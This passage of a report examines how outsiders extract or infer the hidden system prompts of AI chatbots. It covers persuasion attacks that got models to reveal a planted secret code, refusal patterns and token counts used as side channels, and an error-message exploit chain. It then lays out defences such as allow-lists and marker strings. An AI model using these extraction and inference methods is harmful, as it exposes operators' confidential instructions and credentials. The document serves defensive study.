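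A prompt that a system recites may also have missing or altered parts. *PLeak* (2024), an earlier study that used automatically optimised messages, exactly reconstructed the system prompts of 68% of 50 applications on Poe. The gap between the two figures is consistent with this, though they come from different years and samples.

Serpa and colleagues' Nevan project tested models instead of finished applications. They put a random 16-character code in a system prompt and told each model never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to persuade the model to reveal the code. Of 363 models, 296 revealed it and 50 didn't. The team couldn't test the other 17, for reasons such as age checks or audio-only output.

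The 50 models that didn't reveal the code included the newest from the largest companies, such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company's newer models weren't always more resistant, since GPT-5.4 revealed the code although the earlier GPT-5 hadn't. The agent also tried more kinds of attack on these 50 models than on the rest, because it stopped working on a model once it had the code.

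According to Serpa and colleagues, a successful extraction shows that a model put a user's request above its system prompt at least once, but not that it would do so every time or reveal something that looked more sensitive, such as a password. A failed attempt shows only that their own methods didn't work. Still, an operator that builds on one of the newest models probably has a better chance of keeping its prompt secret than Yang and colleagues' figures suggest. Neither study tested this on real applications.

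### Refusals as a signal

Even a refusal can reveal information. Serpa and colleagues gave three models a harmless task, sometimes with a fragment of the secret code mixed in. Without the fragment, each model did the task all 20 times. With it, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro refused 8 times out of 20, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 10 times, and Gemini 3.8 Flash never refused.

If the fragment had made no difference to the Xiaomi model, a gap as large as 8 to 0 would occur about three times in a thousand experiments. The effect is therefore probably real, but the researchers tested only one fragment, which they already knew, and they never recovered the whole code from refusals. MiMo-V2.6-Pro was one of the 50 models that kept the code secret.

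The wording of a refusal is part of the answer, so it isn't metadata. But the pattern of refusals works like a side channel, because an outsider can learn from how the system behaves, whatever the model claims. An instruction to protect a secret more strictly could strengthen this signal, since the model would refuse more requests that come close to the secret. If a separate filter blocks the answer, the reply may also record the refusal in a metadata field.

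### What metadata adds to asking

Asking a model for its prompt has success rates above 80%, which makes it a much better way to get the wording than anything an outsider can do with counts or timings. Prompt inversion, which works from log probabilities, has recovered mostly short prompts under laboratory conditions. People who argue that metadata still matters say that it can be used to check a recited prompt, to detect changes and to make inferences when the model refuses to recite its prompt, but these claims are not equally strong.

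A token count can reveal that a recited prompt is incomplete. Suppose a usage record sent to the browser shows that a simple assistant, with no tools or knowledge base, has 640 hidden tokens. A user gets the assistant to recite its prompt, then sends the recited text as a message in a new conversation and checks how much the input count rises. This measures the text with the system's own tokenizer. If the text comes to 410 tokens, something is missing or the model has paraphrased.

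A text of 634 tokens fits the count, allowing a few for the markers between parts. If the model had made up a text of 200 to 1,200 tokens, with each length equally likely, it would come within 10 tokens of the right figure only about 2% of the time. But a text of the right length can still contain wrong words. For example, changing a refund limit from £50 to £80 would probably leave the token count unchanged.

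The best published example of this kind of check is Shen and colleagues' comparison of recited file titles with the real ones, but it covers files, not prompts. Yang and colleagues checked prompts through developers and repetition rather than token counts, so there is still little evidence of how often a token count would have shown a recited prompt to be wrong.

The case for using input counts to detect prompt changes is stronger. A model can recite the same prompt differently on each attempt, so two different recitals don't prove that anyone edited the prompt. The input count for a fixed message doesn't vary in this way, and reading it takes one ordinary message that filters are unlikely to block.

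Metadata is available even when the model refuses to reveal its prompt, but it gives an outsider only the prompt's length and perhaps its division into fixed and changing parts. That is little help in copying the prompt, though it might be enough to tell whether a company had rewritten its instructions after a scandal.

Metadata has a clearer advantage for questions about lineage and retrieval, which a model may lack the information to answer, however it is prompted. For example, a name in network traffic connected Cursor's Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5.

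### From a small disclosure to a larger attack

Most of the disclosures described so far would do an operator little harm on their own, but they may give an attacker a detail needed for another attack.

The clearest example is a flaw in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, a widely used program for running models. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published on 4 August 2025, describes an error message that included the full name of a block of memory reserved for the server. Outsiders couldn't have guessed the name because it contained a long random string. But another feature of the server accepted such names without checking whether the caller was allowed to use that memory, so an attacker who had seen the error message could read and change data inside the server.

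According to Wiz, this could have given an attacker complete control of the server without a login. The attacker could then have stolen models, read users' data, altered the answers or moved to other machines on the same network. NVIDIA acknowledged the report the day after Wiz sent it in May, and fixed the chain in version 25.07. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Nir Ohfeld of Wiz knew of no real attacks at the time, and the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists exploitation as "none" in its entry for the error message.

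The error message was dangerous because the server let anyone who knew the name use the memory. Removing the name from the message would have blocked this route, but the missing permission check was the more serious fault, since the name could have leaked another way.

Leaked prompts can also help attackers. Yang and colleagues cite a reported flaw in Windsurf, a coding agent, that let an attacker use details from the prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and obtain configuration files. In their own study, 1.6% of the leaking applications, or about 17, exposed secrets such as keys or private addresses. One was a popular travel planner whose prompt contained a key for a mapping service. Anyone who obtained the prompt could have used the service at the developer's expense.

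### Akamai's test of public assistants

An attacker may not need the prompt or any metadata to plan an attack. In June 2026, Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, published a test of chatbots on more than 170 websites. The company asked short, polite questions about what each assistant could do and did not try to extract prompts or secrets. Questions about capabilities succeeded 85% of the time, and questions about what the assistant would refuse succeeded 40% of the time. When asked about searching documents, the assistants confirmed 54% of the time that they could.

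Akamai calls this "AI reconnaissance" and argues that attackers can use the answers to write more convincing requests. For example, an attacker who knows that an assistant searches support documents might try to plant a misleading one where the assistant will find it. The company says its percentages are a lower bound because it used only single, simple questions.

Akamai also sells a firewall for AI applications, so it has an interest in presenting these answers as a threat. Telling customers what it can do is part of an assistant's job, and Akamai says that not every answer was sensitive. The percentages count informative answers, not successful attacks, so they can't show how much the information would have helped anyone. A model's answers may also describe abilities the model doesn't have. An outsider could check some of these descriptions with metadata, since a source list or a tool-token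 count above zero is better evidence of a search than the model's statement that it searched.

### Does a system prompt need to be secret?

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* argues that developers should not treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control. When a leaked prompt does damage, OWASP blames the application's design rather than the leak itself. For example, the developer should not have put a password in the prompt, or should have checked permissions in ordinary code instead of relying on the prompt to stop one customer from reading another's records. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules from how the application responds, even if they never see the wording.

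One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt gives a daily transaction limit of $5,000. A customer who learns the figure gains nothing if the bank's own systems reject payments above it. If only the chatbot enforces the limit, that weak enforcement is a problem even if the prompt never leaks.

OWASP published a new edition of its list on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). It replaces the entry on system prompts with a broader one called Hidden Context Exposure. The training company SecureFlag says the new entry covers retrieved text and tool descriptions as well as the system prompt, and applies when an attacker has "extracted, inferred, or reconstructed" them. Inference from metadata therefore fits the new category much better than the old one. The advice is still to assume that outsiders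 can discover the hidden text.

The main objection is that a prompt can be worth protecting even if it contains no passwords. Yang and colleagues call prompts intellectual property, and every prompt in their leaked set contained the task instructions and rules that someone would need to copy the application. People also pay for prompts on PromptBase, an online shop. Serpa and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which researchers copied 46% of a sample of PromptBase prompts for 1 to 12% of the sale price.

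The PromptBase result supports both sides. It shows that people pay for prompts, but also that researchers could copy them from the single free example of output in each listing, without seeing the prompts themselves. A company whose main asset is a prompt would therefore be in a weak position even if the prompt never leaked. Larkfield would lose less if a competitor read its prompt, because the competitor still wouldn't have its policy records, claims staff or fraud model.

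The other objection is that seeing the prompt helps attackers plan. Knowing which phrases trigger a refusal saves them some trial and error, and 0.8% of the leaking applications exposed rules for defending the underlying model against attacks. OWASP's argument is compatible with this objection because it is advice on where to put the defences. A developer can follow it and still prefer not to publish the prompt.

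The platforms disagree about how serious the problem is. All six acknowledged Yang and colleagues' report, but only Alibaba and Baidu gave it a severity rating, which was medium. OpenAI excludes model safety issues from its bug bounty because it doesn't consider them separate bugs that it can fix directly.

OWASP has the better argument on security, since a rule that works only while nobody knows it is likely to fail eventually. The commercial case for secrecy is reasonable and might justify removing a prompt from error messages and logs, which has little downside, but it probably doesn't justify a defence that makes the answers noticeably worse.

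### Uses for customers, auditors and rights holders

A customer who pays for a particular model has good reason to check whether a different one is answering. Token counts can show signs of a switch, and so can model names, which is how ChatGPT users noticed that OpenAI was silently switching models.

An auditor can use the input count to notice when an assistant changes after approval. Suppose a regulator's auditor reviews and approves Larkfield's assistant in March, then sends it the same greeting in a new conversation every week. If the input count jumps in May, the auditor can ask Larkfield whether it has added a new rule for rejecting claims or only changed a setting. An unchanged count would not prove that the assistant was still the one the auditor approved.

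These inferences may be the only way for rights holders to start finding out whether an AI system uses their work. An author whose book appears in an assistant's source list has a concrete reason to ask how it got there. An inference from answers alone is much weaker, especially for a publisher that tests thousands of titles, so a positive result justifies asking for records but not accusing anyone.

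Reporting leaks can also help developers. Promptfoo's *Black-Box System Prompt Leakage in Real-World LLM Applications*, a summary of Yang and colleagues' study, reports that the researchers informed 368 developers and that at least one cancelled an exposed key as a result.

Unlike attacks, these uses are vulnerable to dishonest reporting. The operator or provider controls the software that writes the model name and token counts, so a dishonest company could alter them once it knew that customers or auditors relied on them. Timings and the tokenizer's effect on a bill are harder to fake consistently, but also harder to interpret. An auditor who needs certainty has to see the operator's records, and can then use outside measurements to test whether those records are complete.

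## How can an operator find and reduce what its system gives away?

An operator can run the same tests as an outsider, and it already knows the right answers. It can also change a secret and see which parts of the reply change with it. To reduce the leaks it finds, the operator has to decide what each field in a reply is for and include only the fields it has approved.

### Capturing what an account receives

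Larkfield's reviewers should use an ordinary customer account on a network outside the company, because a staff account may receive different fields. They should record every message between the browser and the server, including the headers, and do the same for the phone app. A streamed answer arrives as a series of events, and the usage record often comes in the last one, after the text.

Besides asking a question the system can answer, the reviewers should file a claim, upload a photo, ask something the knowledge base can't answer, stop an answer halfway and send a message that is too long. Failures often go through different code from successes, so an error may include a field that is missing from normal replies. The reviewers should also download the page's scripts and unpack the app to look for source maps, prompts and keys.

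Some output never passes through the chat page. AppSec Labs, a security-testing company, asks its clients to identify everything that uses the model's output, including logs, notifications and generated documents. At Larkfield, that might include the email confirming a claim.

A customer may also be able to get fields that the page never requests, such as log probabilities or search results. The reviewers should add the options for these fields to the browser's request by hand and check whether the server passes them to the provider.

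The engineers can then run a test that outsiders can't. On a test copy of the assistant, they add one sentence to the system prompt, replay the same 20 messages and compare the replies with the earlier ones. Some fields vary between runs anyway, so they need to replay each version several times. If the input count is 15 tokens higher every time, that count reveals the edit. They can repeat the test with a new document in the knowledge base, a different model or a new fraud threshold, but it only finds leaks of the secrets they think to change.

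### Deciding what to do with each field

For each field, the reviewers write down who needs it, who sees it and what it discloses, then decide whether to keep, remove, round, delay or replace it. Before Larkfield's review, account holders received everything in this table. Someone watching the network could also measure the streamed pieces.

| Field | Who needs it | What it discloses | Decision | Reason |
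|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and cached token counts | Engineers, accounts staff | Length of the hidden prompt and where it starts to vary | Remove | Policyholders don't pay by the token |
| Provider's request identifier | Support staff | Possibly the provider, from the format | Replace with a random identifier | Customers can still quote it when they report a fault |
| Model name | Engineers, auditors | The base model | Replace with a release number | People can cite a version without learning its lineage |
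| Search queries | Engineers | Hidden instructions, such as a check for fraud | Remove | Policyholders can check the sources instead |
| Relevance scores | Engineers | Whether a submitted passage is in the knowledge base | Remove | They don't show whether an answer is right |
| Source file names | Policyholders, as references | Internal documents and drafts | Replace with public titles | Policyholders need a reference to check the answer |
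| Time each source changed | Policyholders | The update schedule | Round to the date | The date is enough to spot an old policy wording |
| Risk score and feature names | Investigators | What the fraud model checks | Remove | Any reasons for a refusal belong in the decision letter |
| Error details | Engineers | Hosts, limits and internal names | Replace with a general message | Engineers can find the details by request identifier |
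| Streamed pieces of the answer | Policyholders | Token lengths | Delay slightly and send in batches | A short wait hides the length of each token |

Removing the sources altogether would harm customers. Suppose the assistant misreads a customer's policy and tells her that her fence isn't covered. If the answer cites section 4, she can read that section and claim anyway. Without the citation, she might give up money she is owed. Larkfield would gain no secrecy, because she already has the policy.

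Rounding works for the date but not for token counts, because users control the length of their own messages. Suppose the ferry company from the earlier example rounded its input counts down to the nearest 1,000. With 1,852 hidden tokens, a short message would give a count of 1,000. A passenger could lengthen her message until the count changed to 2,000. This would happen at 148 tokens, and subtracting 148 from 2,000 would give her 1,852. She would need about ten messages if she halved the range of possible lengths each time. Each message would have to avoid triggering a search, but rounding would still protect the company only from casual readers.

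### Building the reply on the server

The browser can't enforce any of these decisions, because attackers can bypass it and call the API directly, as *API 03:2023* points out.

The server should therefore use an allow-list, a list of the only fields it may send. *Broken object property level authorization* reproduces OWASP's advice to pick out specific properties instead of converting a whole object to text. For each chat reply, Larkfield's server would start with an empty object and copy in the answer, the public source titles and dates, its own request identifier and the release number. A field the provider added later wouldn't reach the customer, because no code would copy it.

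The same advice includes checking each response against a schema, a formal description of what it may contain. This catches mistakes in the code that builds the response, but only if the schema is strict. In JSON Schema, a common schema format, a response with extra fields passes unless the schema explicitly forbids them.

An approved field can still contain the wrong thing. If someone uploads a document without a public title, the software might put the file name in the title field, and the schema would accept it because both are text. Larkfield could avoid this by keeping a separate table of public titles and refusing to cite any document that isn't in it. Requests need an allow-list too, so that customers can't switch on log probabilities.

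The engineers can turn the review into an automatic test that runs before every release. It would repeat the captures, list every field and header, and stop the release if it found one that nobody had approved. Providers and gateways change their replies between Larkfield's releases, so the company should run the test on the live service every day as well.

### Credentials, permissions and marker strings

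An allow-list for fields doesn't control what the model writes in its answer. Since users can often get a model to repeat its prompt, OWASP advises developers to keep credentials, database names and permission structures where the model can't read them directly.

SecureFlag gives the example of a support chatbot prompted to send customers with the tier code GOLD_42A to a premium agent. An attacker who obtains the prompt can claim to have that code. The attack works because the chatbot relies on what the customer types, so the application should look up the tier from the customer's login instead.

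Larkfield's policy tool needs the same protection. When the model requests a policy, the server should check that it belongs to the logged-in user, whatever instructions the model has received. If a tool needs a key for an outside service, the server can add the key when it makes the call, so the model never receives it. OWASP also recommends using separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access and giving each agent only the permissions it needs.

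An operator can detect leaks of the hidden prompt's text by including a marker, which is a random string with no other purpose, such as 16 characters chosen from the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ such strings, so a model is extremely unlikely to produce the right one by chance. If the marker appears in an answer or a customer's log export, someone or something has copied the hidden text.

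A marker also helps an operator tell a real leak from a prompt the model invented. Acunetix says such invented prompts can cause false alarms in its vulnerability scanner.

A missing marker is much weaker evidence, since a model can paraphrase its prompt, leave out the marker or encode the text. The early draft checklist *V5. Secure LLM Integration* suggests measuring the entropy of answers (roughly how random their characters look) to catch encoded text, and flagging unusually long answers. Both checks will sometimes flag harmless answers, such as those containing computer code.

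Streaming makes a marker harder to find because it may arrive in several pieces. To block a 16-character marker before the customer has all of it, the server has to hold back up to 15 characters whenever the latest text matches the start of the marker.

Larkfield could put different markers in the system prompt, the tool definitions and the fraud guide to learn which one leaked. Every customer should get the same marker in the system prompt, because customers with different markers couldn't share the prefix cache. Like other text filters, markers can't detect leaks through token counts or timings.

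### How leaks return after a review

Suppose Larkfield finishes its review in March with an allow-list for the body of each reply. In June it moves to a new gateway, which puts the provider's name and the price of each request in the headers. Larkfield's server copies those headers to the browser, and the allow-list, which covers only the body, doesn't remove them. The automatic test would catch this only if it records headers as well as body fields.

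In August, another team lets insurance brokers download logs of their clients' conversations, including the search queries that Larkfield removed from the chat page. A test that checks only the chat page will still pass, so the engineers need to add one that downloads the logs from a broker's account.

Errors can get past the filter too. If the provider rejects a message for being too long, the program may stop before building the approved reply, and the web framework may send the provider's error instead. If that error included the request's length, it would reveal the input count that Larkfield had removed. The outermost part of the server should replace any error that other code hasn't handled. Larkfield's engineers can test this in a trial system by making each component fail on purpose.

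### Who needs the metadata

Larkfield can remove the token counts without harming its policyholders because they pay for insurance, not for tokens. But a software company that pays by the token needs the counts to check its bill. If the seller adds hidden instructions and charges for them, the customer has a strong claim to know their length. A seller that wants to keep the length secret could charge by the message or count only the customer's own text, and set prices that cover the hidden instructions.

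Engineers need traces to find out why an answer was wrong, and sometimes they need the full prompt and the retrieved passages. If Larkfield stores this text separately, as OpenTelemetry recommends, it can also delete the text sooner than the timings and counts. But if it deletes the text too soon, it may be unable to investigate a complaint that arrives months later.

Researchers need to know which version of a system they tested. Suppose a consumer group finds that Larkfield's assistant gives wrong advice about floods in 12% of cases, and a second test six months later finds 5%. Without a stable identifier, the group can't tell whether Larkfield changed the assistant between the tests. A release number would show this, without revealing what had changed, if Larkfield updated it with every change to the model, the system prompt or the search settings. A company that sells access to models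 should give the exact model version, because customers need to retest their software when the model changes.

Confidence values are useful too, since an application can use them to send uncertain cases to a person. OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* recommends obscuring them because many attacks rely on detailed output, but adds that this doesn't help if the attacker can use the same model or a similar one. This limits what Larkfield would gain, because its assistant came from an open-weight model. Hiding the fraud score from customers makes more sense, because outsiders have no copy of the fraud model and investigators can still see the score in their own system.

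### Standards to test against

An operator can base its checks on OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), whose first stable version has 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters. Each requirement has a level from 1, for every AI system, to 3, for systems such as critical infrastructure. OWASP says most systems in production should aim for at least Level 2. Larkfield could also use the requirements to question a gateway company before buying its service.

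A Japanese translation of the chapter *Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance*, apparently from an earlier draft, includes a requirement, written in English, for operators to verify that output filters detect and block answers that repeat parts of the system prompt word for word. A marker string could help meet this Level 2 requirement, but a filter that looked only for the marker would miss other parts of the prompt.

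The standard covers technical controls and leaves governance to documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The UK government's code of practice for AI security, published in January 2025, is also relevant to release numbers because it calls for developers to log changes to system prompts.

These documents list what an operator should check, but meeting a requirement doesn't prove that a system leaks less. Larkfield would learn more by counting the unapproved fields in its own captures before and after the changes. It should also weigh this risk against others. OWASP's 2026 list of ten risks ranks prompt injection first and hidden context exposure eighth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

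### What EU law requires companies to disclose

Some information about a system's origins has to be public. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Larkfield doesn't have to publish one just for using such a model. Its contractor probably doesn't either, because under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if its further training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

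The Commission's template asks providers to name the large public datasets they used and list the websites that supplied the most content. The list must cover the top 10% of domains by amount of content collected, though small companies can give a shorter list. Providers that license data from rights holders must say so and state what types of content the licences cover.

Under the Act, the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, to protect trade secrets, and it doesn't have to list individual works. Providers also prepare more detailed technical documentation for regulators, who must keep it confidential. An author who finds her publisher's website in the summary has better evidence than she could get from a tokenizer. If the website isn't there, she learns little, because the provider can leave out 90% of the domains.

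The Act's voluntary code of practice goes further for the most capable models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report that describes how they intend the model to behave and includes the system prompt. Regulators may therefore see prompts that the public can't.

### Which laboratories publish their prompts

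In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight AI companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading chat systems. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

Anthropic started publishing Claude's system prompts in August 2024. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reports that the company said this would help developers and the public understand how the models work. Some experts also thought it would give Anthropic an advantage over competitors such as OpenAI.

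The published text is only part of what the model receives. Anthropic's *System prompts* says the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions for other chats, including those with web search turned on.

Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found signs of another gap. The new prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, but the model could still describe rules for using it. When he asked where the rules came from, the model's answer was that extra blocks for individual tools followed its core prompt. A model can be wrong about its own prompt, so this isn't proof, but it fits Anthropic's statement that other versions exist.

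Publishing a prompt can also reveal a company's concerns. Willison noticed that Anthropic had added a long section against reproducing song lyrics to the new prompt within days of news that two music publishers were suing it, and he doubted that this was a coincidence. He also noticed that the current date came near the end of the prompt, which makes sense for prefix caching.

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after two unauthorised changes. The second, in May 2025, led Grok to make racially charged statements. In a statement that Willison quoted that July, the company said "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do".

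That same month, xAI blamed a line in the system prompt for antisemitic replies from Grok, but the line didn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. As of September 2026, the company, now called SpaceXAI, had last updated its public collection on 18 November 2025, so the collection is weak evidence of what Grok receives now. The lack of updates may be why Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major laboratory publishing the prompts of its chat systems.

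OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave and which instructions take priority. According to UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide, this is the main document OpenAI publishes on system instructions, and the other material in circulation comes from third parties or possible leaks. The Model Spec describes what OpenAI intends, but doesn't provide the exact text that ChatGPT received on a given day.

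Willison suggested that xAI automatically publish each new prompt when deploying it. An operator that does this should remove the marker string from the published copy. Otherwise, anyone could paste the string into a conversation, get the assistant to repeat it and set off a false alarm.
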